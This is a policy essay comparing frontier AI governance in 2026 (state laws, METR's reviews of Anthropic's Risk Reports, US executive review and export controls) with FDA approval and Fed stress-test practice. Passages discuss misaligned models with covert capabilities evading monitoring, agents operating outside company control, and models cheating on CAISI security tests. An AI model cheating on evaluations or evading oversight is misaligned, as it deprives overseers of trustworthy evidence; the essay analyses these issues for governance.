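California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific about the content but makes a company's own promises legally binding. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing their thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside evaluators, and explain any material change within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. If a developer fails to follow its own framework, the state's attorney general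 can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company of this size. Calvin, for example, puts Anthropic's computing deals at $500 billion.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must publish a similar framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, which was the only provision under which a court might have decided whether a model was safe enough.

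A law that enforces a company's promises gives the company a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High for hacking, and its framework linked that level to safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act alone for long periods. A precise threshold would have left less room for dispute but been easier to breach.

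Companies can also choose which document the law enforces. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California. Calvin describes it as weaker than Anthropic's main policy, with nothing binding on how the company uses models internally. California requires a framework to cover internal use, but a general description is enough. OpenAI has divided its documents similarly. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation and notes that it includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. Readers who compare the companies' best-known frameworks may therefore be comparing promises that no authority can enforce.

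### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Under its new policy, Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough mainly in its Risk Reports, which outside reviewers have begun to check. The August 2026 report is the best test of this approach so far. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) as low for models up to mid-July.

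Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities they would need to cause harm unnoticed. It also claims that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, citing experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Further claims concern monitoring and other protections, which Anthropic thought only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned across the board.

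In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

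So METR accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. Why the risk was low matters for the next model. A more capable model trained in the same way might also be safe if good alignment kept the risk low, but if the reason was limited ability, that reassurance weakens with each release, and Anthropic has released more capable models since July.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring, one of the main protections, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

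METR's access was also limited. It worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes that didn't affect its conclusions. Still, METR was judging evidence Anthropic had selected, which made it hard to notice anything Anthropic had left out or never looked for.

Anthropic has since let METR see much more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's, which is in line with the voluntary White House accord of September. The company said it could not publish everything itself because some of the information would help criminals or competitors.

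The first results, published in November, concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic originally defined its threshold for this capability as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, but has since revised the wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers.

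Wider access gave METR a better basis for its judgement but made that judgement harder for outsiders to check. METR could at least list what it was not allowed to discuss, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR deserves that trust, arguing that it has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. But its published criticism suggests that these ties have not silenced it. In May, METR's review of an earlier Risk Report (METR (2026)) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research,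 and METR expected at the time that the company would revise the public text. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a release.

### Are frameworks a third kind of standard?

The developer writes a frontier safety framework alone, so the standard is self-set rather than negotiated or prescribed. When the FDA cancelled its agreement with Amarin, it had to give reasons, and Amarin could appeal. A company that changes its own threshold, however, doesn't have to answer to anyone else unless the law requires it to.

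Suppose Halyard, the fictional hacking company, promises not to release any model that can take over a well-defended network. Its next model succeeds in two of ten attempts. Halyard could keep its promise and not release the model. It could also decide that the network was not well defended, or publish a new version of its framework that sets the limit at five successes in ten attempts. California's law would require Halyard to publish and justify the new limit, but Halyard would not need anyone to accept the justification.

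The claim that frameworks are a separate kind is weaker once law is involved. Under the EU code, officials prescribe the subjects and procedures, and each developer supplies the numbers. This is much like the FDA's special controls, except that under the code no official has to accept the numbers before release. If the AI Office regularly pressed developers to change their tiers, the numbers would become partly negotiated too. METR's exchange with Anthropic in May also resembled a negotiation over evidence, though one side had no power to refuse.

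Frameworks are therefore best seen as a third answer to who writes the standard, and one that legislators can combine with the other two.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Even a good standard for releasing models would miss some of what METR examined. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and an outsider who tests only the finished product learns little about the company's monitoring or security. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed that frontier AI law regulate companies instead of individual models. The law would cover a company based on, for example, its total spending on AI research, and would hold it responsible for how it trains, protects, tests and uses its models.

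Regulating developers according to their research spending would avoid some of the problems with compute thresholds, because a billion-dollar research budget is hard to hide, however little computing power a single model needs. Supervisors also would not need to decide whether each update counts as a new product. California has partly adopted this approach by imposing its fullest duties on developers with high revenue.

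METR tried a version of this kind of assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It spent a month studying AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the risk that some might operate without the company's control. The companies took part voluntarily. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation that includes embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

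The banking comparison is less reassuring than Amodei suggests. German supervisors approved banks' risk models but failed to catch the low risk estimates that let banks hold less capital. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions, as FDA officials seem to have done with Biogen. A small company with a cheap but dangerous model could fall outside the law. Even a supervisor who is satisfied with a company's procedures will sometimes face a model that might be too dangerous to release, and will need to know what evidence would show whether it is.

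## How has the United States reviewed frontier models since June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its newest. It lifted both restrictions within three weeks, without having published a standard for either company to meet. The White House says it finished a framework for such reviews in August but has kept the text secret.

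| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary review | President Trump |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department, using export controls |
| 26 June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group only | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models began to return | The Commerce Department, which had lifted its controls the day before |
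| 8 July | Axios reported that OpenAI could launch GPT-5.6 widely | The administration |
| 1 August | The White House completed the review framework | Federal agencies, under orders to design it with developers |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a safety accord | The companies and the president |
| 3 December | The White House announced deadlines under the accord | The companies and the administration's AI task force |

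### What the order set up

The government was testing frontier models before the order. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had public agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, as Tillipman (2026) recounts in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*.

The White House planned to build on this with an order that gave officials up to 90 days to review a new model. In May, it cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours before the start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had called Trump that morning to object. Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit twelve days after the cancellation.

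Under the White House order, a developer may ask whether a model it is still building will qualify as a covered frontier model. If the model qualifies, the developer and the government can jointly choose the "trusted partners" that receive it after the government's early access. These partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before criminals have anything as capable.

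The NSA's classified benchmark determines which models the government wants to examine, but the order doesn't specify what result would make a model safe enough to release. Formally, it didn't need to, because developers could release a model whatever the government found. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* told clients on signing day that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of their release dates. The firm also expected careful negotiation over what information developers would hand over and who would see it.

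A developer has little power to challenge a designation because the order creates no legally enforceable rights. About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued testing internally.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company responded by disabling both models for everyone.

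Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and far fewer users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. After seeing a demonstration, it judged the results minor and found that other public models could produce them too. Anthropic later said the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*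 (2026).

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no account, so outsiders can't tell whether the company was right. Anthropic also said that US officials, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the launch. A regulator can reasonably change its mind when new evidence turns up, as the FDA did with Amarin's drug, but the FDA took that evidence to a public advisory committee. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the case against Fable 5 rested on verbal evidence, with no report of an evaluation by experts.

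Anthropic disputed the decision publicly but complied the same evening, then negotiated in private. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned gradually, with tighter safeguards that routed more requests to weaker models. Anthropic said it had clearance to release Mythos 5 to US organisations.

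The two sides had therefore agreed on conditions for one product, which is a negotiated standard of sorts. But they agreed only after the government had pulled the product from the market, and nobody outside the talks knows what test the new safeguards had to pass.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its plans and its models' abilities before it announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model first to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The Center for American Progress quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light for a broad launch".

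OpenAI could legally have refused, since the government had only made a request. But OpenAI's main competitor had its best models off the market at the time, and OpenAI could not be sure what would happen if it refused. The government has not explained what worried it about GPT-5.6 or what it learned in the twelve days before it relented.

Some critics suspect that the administration acted against Anthropic out of hostility. The two had been fighting since February over military use of the company's models, and the Defense Department had tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expresses doubt that the model seriously frightened officials. The restriction on OpenAI, which was on better terms with the government, counts against hostility as the explanation and suggests that officials were worried about hacking more generally.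 Officials gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, but Anthropic had already launched its model and OpenAI had not.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The framework was due within 60 days of the order. The White House says it met the deadline on 1 August, but has described the contents only in general terms. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested information about the framework, its legal authority and the participating companies, then sued four federal offices on 1 September.

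Allen says the framework covers models whose developers keep their code private. This would leave out open-weight models, although the best of them trail closed models on hacking tasks by only months. But according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers, who has read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

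On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements and procedures, which a developer would need to read before it could argue that officials had misapplied them.

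### Access for the UK institute

The administration had at some point asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI new models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed this request. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented, and the reasons for the request and its reversal remain unknown.

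The companies could in theory have ignored this request too. If the request had stayed in effect, the public would have lost one of its few independent sources of evidence about new models, at a time when CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing. Early access seems to have resumed, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the week before OpenAI published the model's system card in November.

### The September accord

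Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

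The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December after the companies met with its task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Each company must have "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

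The companies write these standards themselves. An auditor might find that a company's controls meet its own standard without judging whether the standard is strict enough. The auditors have no deadline, and the accord doesn't make a model's release depend on what they find.

Another weakness, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire the firm that designed its controls, another could hire a complete outsider and give it far more access, and both would have kept the same promise. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from formal qualifications for auditors, but QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case suggests that the objection is sound.

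The accord mainly covers how a company manages risk, so it doesn't replace the review of individual models, but it does give developers something to show officials when a model raises concern. On 9 October, the task force also went beyond voluntary promises in one respect, announcing that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration's main argument is that delay would help China. Trump said in May that the United States was ahead and that he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead". In the order, the administration condemns "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to collaborate with companies. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences.

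A long review could certainly cause a backlog. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which developers released six models in three months. If models arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per month and each review lasts $W$ months, the average number under review at once is

$$L=\lambda W$$

If developers submitted two models a month, the government would have six under review at a time with a three-month limit, but only two with a one-month limit. The shorter limit reduces the number of specialists the government needs and saves developers time. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that 30 days may be too short to find some risks, and that the order relies on existing budgets.

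Cooperation also helps a government that doesn't yet know what to test. Companies may share more about an unfinished model if they don't expect to be punished for it, and officials can adjust their questions without changing a regulation. The threat of export controls weakens this argument, because a developer that has seen a competitor's product withdrawn because of a safety report has a reason to share less.

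Tillipman, a critic of the arrangement, accepts that the benchmark's questions should stay secret so that developers can't game the test. But Tillipman argues that the government can still publish what the standard means, how officials designate a model and how a developer can object. China similarly publishes its pass marks but not the tests that officials run on each chatbot.

### Has the government created a licensing system?

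The strongest evidence that the United States in effect licenses frontier models comes from June. For 18 days, Anthropic legally needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its models. OpenAI then held back its model until officials were satisfied. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written the day OpenAI announced this, argued that the order had created an involuntary approval regime. Conner made the same case for the Center for American Progress and in Lawfare, so those two articles are not independent. But Cato, which opposes most regulation of AI, also concluded that the country had "a licensing system in disguise".

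The order's disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model without relying on the order. The Center for American Progress sees a stark contradiction between the disclaimer and the action against Anthropic, but the order's wording does not support that reading. This distinction offers little reassurance to a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review.

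Cato thinks the arrangement is in some ways worse than a formal licence. An agency like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and allow an appeal, within limits set by Congress. The comparison is somewhat generous to the FDA, since Moderna and uniQure complained of sudden changes there too. But Moderna could publish the agency's letters and dispute the word "acceptable", whereas Anthropic had received no details to dispute. Even before the June restrictions, Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

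The government can also apply pressure as a customer. Tillipman explains that an agency buying AI could favour bidders that had taken part in the review, and later make participation a condition of bidding. A company that builds a product for the government on another developer's model might then require that developer to take part too. FedRAMP, a security review for cloud computing services, similarly began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and eventually entered the law.

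In June, the United States had something very close to approval regulation as defined here, at least for these two companies. It is harder to establish whether it still does. The order's text is consistent with a framework under which officials only ask questions, but also with one that companies are afraid to leave. The public can't tell which it is without seeing the document or learning how officials have treated later models.

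### Should the review be mandatory?

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order's main flaw is that review is voluntary, so it can't bind a reckless developer or one that cooperates today and changes its mind next year. Mandatory review has had support inside the administration, where Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug". Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies also asked for mandatory testing in May. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

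Just Security argues that mandatory review of models' hacking abilities is practical because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. Those results are easier to judge than, say, tests for harmful advice, but the cheating that CAISI found on security tasks shows that they still need interpretation.

The dispute over Fable 5 was about whether the safeguards on the public version were good enough. A benchmark of hacking ability would not have settled it, because Anthropic had never denied that the underlying model was good at hacking. Nobody has published a pass mark for safeguards. A mandatory review would need one, or a procedure for agreeing on one with each developer.

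### One agency that sets and applies the test

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. No outside expert is positioned to catch a flaw in the benchmark. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

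This would help with technical mistakes, but the assessors would not be fully independent. The centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they might hesitate to criticise the NSA's benchmark. Tillipman's proposal separates the roles more clearly. CAISI would publish a common method, accredited outside assessors would run the tests, and the NSA would supply classified threat information. CAISI would need more money and legal authority to do this.

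The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access is valuable, and the order gives no rule for who gets it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving a new model to only one political party before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but published criteria would make such favouritism easier to detect.

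### Bills in Congress

Cato and the Center for American Progress disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both want Congress to put the government's powers into law. Cato wants a narrow regime limited to significant risks, with clear constitutional checks. The Center would let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government disclosed the restriction and the developer could challenge it in court. Under its proposal, Congress might also be able to overrule the president. The Center describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

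The Congressional Research Service points to two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require developers to have certain AI systems evaluated before use. It mainly addresses discrimination, so it would add to a review of hacking ability rather than replace one. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 comes closer to replacing the June arrangement because it outlines rules for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. State legislatures have written their own transparency laws, which leave the decision to release a model with the company.

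## Are similar cases treated alike, and can outsiders check?

Outsiders have to compare a regulator's decisions to check whether it treats companies consistently, so they depend on what it publishes. The FDA publishes enough about the drugs it approves that researchers have tried to check its consistency.

### How much evidence did approved drugs have?

In a 2014 JAMA paper, Downing and colleagues examined the FDA's files on the 188 new drugs it approved for 206 medical uses from 2005 to 2012. They counted 448 pivotal trials, which the FDA relied on to judge whether a drug worked. About 89% of these trials assigned patients to treatments at random, and 87% compared the drug with a placebo or another treatment.

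The amount of evidence varied much more. The median use had two pivotal trials, but 37% had only one. The median number of patients per use was 760, yet a quarter of uses had 270 or fewer and another quarter had 1,550 or more. For 45% of uses, every pivotal trial had a surrogate as its main endpoint.

A second trial is a strong protection against luck. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial. Its chance of succeeding in two independent trials is

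$$0.025^2=0.000625$$

or 1 in 1,600, compared with 1 in 40 for a single trial. The FDA can narrow this gap by demanding a stronger result from a lone trial or looking for supporting evidence elsewhere.

FDA approvals have increasingly relied on single trials. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* compares three periods, using approvals with complete public records.

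| Share of approved uses with | 1995–1997 | 2005–2007 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two pivotal trials | 80.6% | 60.3% | 52.8% |
| Only trials without a control group | 4.0% | 12.7% | 17.0% |
| At least one trial lasting six months | 25.8% | 34.9% | 46.2% |

The FDA accepted fewer trials but more often had a long one, so its standard did not simply become looser.

### Which differences have a good reason?

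Much of the variation depends on the disease. If an advanced cancer almost never shrinks untreated, a trial without a control group can be fairly convincing. The same design would be nearly worthless for depression, because many patients improve on a placebo. According to *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology*, 55 of the 448 trials in the 2014 study were for cancer, and 52.7% of those were not randomised. That is about 29 of the roughly 48 non-randomised trials for all diseases. Outside cancer, only about one trial in 20 was not randomised.

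Rare diseases also justify smaller or fewer trials, because there may not be enough patients for more. HMP Global Learning Network reported that Downing noted this flexibility towards rare and life-threatening diseases. Drugs for these diseases make up a large share of approvals. *Participation of the elderly, women, and minorities in pivotal trials* covers 92 uses approved from 2011 to 2013, of which 30 had the FDA's rare-disease status and 28 were for cancer. A change in the kinds of drugs companies develop could therefore explain part of the trend towards single trials.

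Other differences have nothing to do with the disease. The FDA went back to accepting uniQure's three-year data after its leaders changed, and a reviewer of a later muscular dystrophy drug felt bound by the weak evidence the agency had accepted for eteplirsen. To measure how common this is, researchers would have to compare drugs for the same disease, with similar numbers of patients and similar existing treatments. Averages across all diseases can't separate these differences from the ones the disease explains. If the FDA demanded two trials of 760 patients for every drug, it would look perfectly consistent in these figures, but people with rare diseases would get very few new treatments.

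A frontier AI regulator would give researchers far fewer decisions to compare. The FDA approved about 24 new drugs a year in the period Downing and colleagues studied, while only a few companies release frontier models. Outsiders would therefore need to read the reasons for each decision.

### What the FDA publishes, and when

When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it has to publish its review file within 30 days. The file includes the medical and statistical reviews and any disagreement among the staff. It often also includes minutes and letters from the drug's development, with commercial secrets blacked out. If the agency consults an advisory committee, it publishes the briefing documents at least two business days before the meeting.

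Until recently, outsiders learned much less about rejected drugs. The FDA explains a rejection to the company in a "complete response letter", which it traditionally kept confidential unless it later approved the drug. Investors and patients had to rely on whatever the company chose to announce.

In 2015 Peter Lurie and other FDA staff, who could read the confidential letters, compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases. The press releases covered only 14% of the points in the letters, though this figure exaggerates how much the companies hid, because a press release can reasonably leave out minor points. For 11 letters there was no press release. Of the 32 letters that asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, 19 had a press release that mentioned the request. Seven letters reported a more serious matter, higher death rates among treated patients, and only one company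 disclosed this.

The FDA cited this research in July 2025 when it published more than 200 rejection letters, some already public, for drugs it had since approved. In September 2025 it released another 89, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones promptly after sending them. Companies now have to assume that anyone can check their account of a rejection.

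The letters come only at the end of a review. Advice given before an application generally stays confidential, partly because US law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets. Competitors could learn from a proposed trial what a company is developing, for which patients, and how far along it is. Companies would probably also ask fewer awkward questions if rivals could read them.

The reasons for keeping advice confidential weaken once the product is on sale. Confidentiality also means that two companies can receive different advice on the same question without either knowing. Outsiders usually see the advice only if the company publishes it, as Moderna did. A regulator could publish the agreed evidence plan with its decision, as the FDA partly does for approved drugs. For an AI model, it might also have to remove details of a dangerous ability before publishing.

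### Should a regulator keep its test secret?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, faced this question over its annual stress test. The test does not decide whether a bank may operate, so it is not approval regulation, but it is a prescribed standard with a lot of money at stake. The Fed invents a severe recession, feeds it and each large bank's data into 21 models, and projects the bank's capital over nine quarters. The result determines the bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold:

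$$\text{buffer}=(c_0-c_{\min})+d$$

Here $c_0$ is the bank's starting capital ratio, $c_{\min}$ is the lowest ratio in the projection, and $d$ is a year of planned dividends, all as percentages of risk-weighted assets. A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9.5% and plans dividends of 0.7% needs a buffer of 3.2%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is $32 billion, so a small change in a model can raise the capital it needs by billions.

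For years the Fed published the recession scenario for its bank stress tests each February and every bank's results in June, but not the full models. From 2019 it described the models' structure and main variables, but not in enough detail for a bank to calculate its own result. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comment on the models, citing changes in the law. Banking groups sued the next day, alleging that the Fed was violating due process and the law on how agencies make rules, according to Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*.

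In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress test models. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that this will let academics and analysts find errors, help banks plan, and give people more confidence that the test is fair. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, complained that banks had never had a meaningful way to appeal.

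Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. He has compared full disclosure to "handing out ... the test in advance", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expects banks to buy more of the assets whose risk the models underestimate, and to make their balance sheets look safer for the test. If many banks buy the same assets, the test itself could create a new danger. He also predicts that banks will object only to the parts of a model that raise their requirements, so each round of comments will push the requirements down. The Fed can't reverse publication if it proves to be a mistake.

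Barr calculated that the proposed changes to the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset much of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model relied on the industry's own estimates.

As a precaution against gaming, the Fed proposed to use each bank's balance sheet from 30 September, so that the figures would be final before it published a draft scenario. A bank then couldn't rearrange its assets to suit the scenario, but it could still prepare for the models, which are public all year.

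The change has already delayed new requirements. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that took the comments into account. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) saw this as the stagnation he had warned about. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks then lost less capital in the June test than in any year since 2020. New buffers would probably have been lower, so the freeze is unlikely to have weakened the banks, though Barr argued that the 2026 test was too mild.

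Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results, which it expects to halve the yearly swings in requirements. The journalist 鲍 reported in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and that the worse result will count. This makes it harder for banks to prepare for just one shock.

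It is too early to tell whether banks are gaming the published models. Barr's concern is credible, since German banks lowered their risk estimates when their capital requirements depended on those estimates. But when the models were secret, nobody outside the Fed could fully check them for mistakes. An AI regulator could publish its scoring rules and pass marks and keep only the questions secret. That compromise wouldn't work for banks, because the formula that scores a loan also shows which loans are treated too leniently.

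### What US law requires of an agency

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court held that an agency may generally choose whether to develop its policy through general rules or through decisions in individual cases, unless Congress has specified otherwise. US law therefore permits both prescribed and negotiated standards, but attaches conditions to each.

An agency that wants to make a binding general rule must normally publish a draft, take public comments and respond to the important ones. It can skip that step for an individual decision. In either case, a court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or treated two similar companies differently without explaining why. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, with a fuller explanation if companies had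 relied on the old policy. It doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better.

A 2025 Supreme Court case on flavoured e-cigarettes shows how far an agency's earlier guidance protects an applicant. Companies need the FDA's permission to sell new tobacco products. The agency had indicated in guidance that long-term trials might not be necessary, then refused two companies' applications because they lacked strong studies showing that flavoured products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones. An appeals court ruled that the FDA had changed its requirements without fair warning. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, finding the decisions consistent enough with the guidance, which had never committed the FDA to one kind of evidence. It sent a separate question about the FDA's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans back to the appeals court.

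If the agency changes its position, vague advice gives a company little protection, while a Special Protocol Assessment gives it a much clearer promise to cite.

A new AI regulator would need authority from Congress. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would accept approval regulation under a new law, but worry that ordinary procedures may be too slow for AI. They advise lawmakers to define when a developer becomes entitled to develop or release a model, since the right to a fair procedure can depend on that entitlement.

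### How secrecy and voluntary review weaken these checks

Courts normally review an agency's final decisions, not its requests. When OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, it had no formal order to challenge. An agency can also adopt a voluntary framework without seeking public comment, because the framework doesn't formally bind anyone.

Anthropic did receive an order, but under export controls. A 2018 law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from ordinary court review. A company can still argue that the government has violated the Constitution. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, did so after the president ordered it to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, even though the case concerned national security. Anthropic might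 have made a similar argument about the details missing from its letter, but Ralls had already bought its wind farms, and it is less clear what right a developer has to offer a model to foreigners.

Classification makes inconsistency hard to prove. The government doesn't have to release properly classified documents under freedom of information law. A judge may read them in private, but the company may then be unable to respond to documents it hasn't seen. The duty to explain a departure from past practice is hard to enforce if nobody outside the government knows what the past practice was. Under the unpublished US framework, a developer can't tell whether officials asked more of it than of a competitor.

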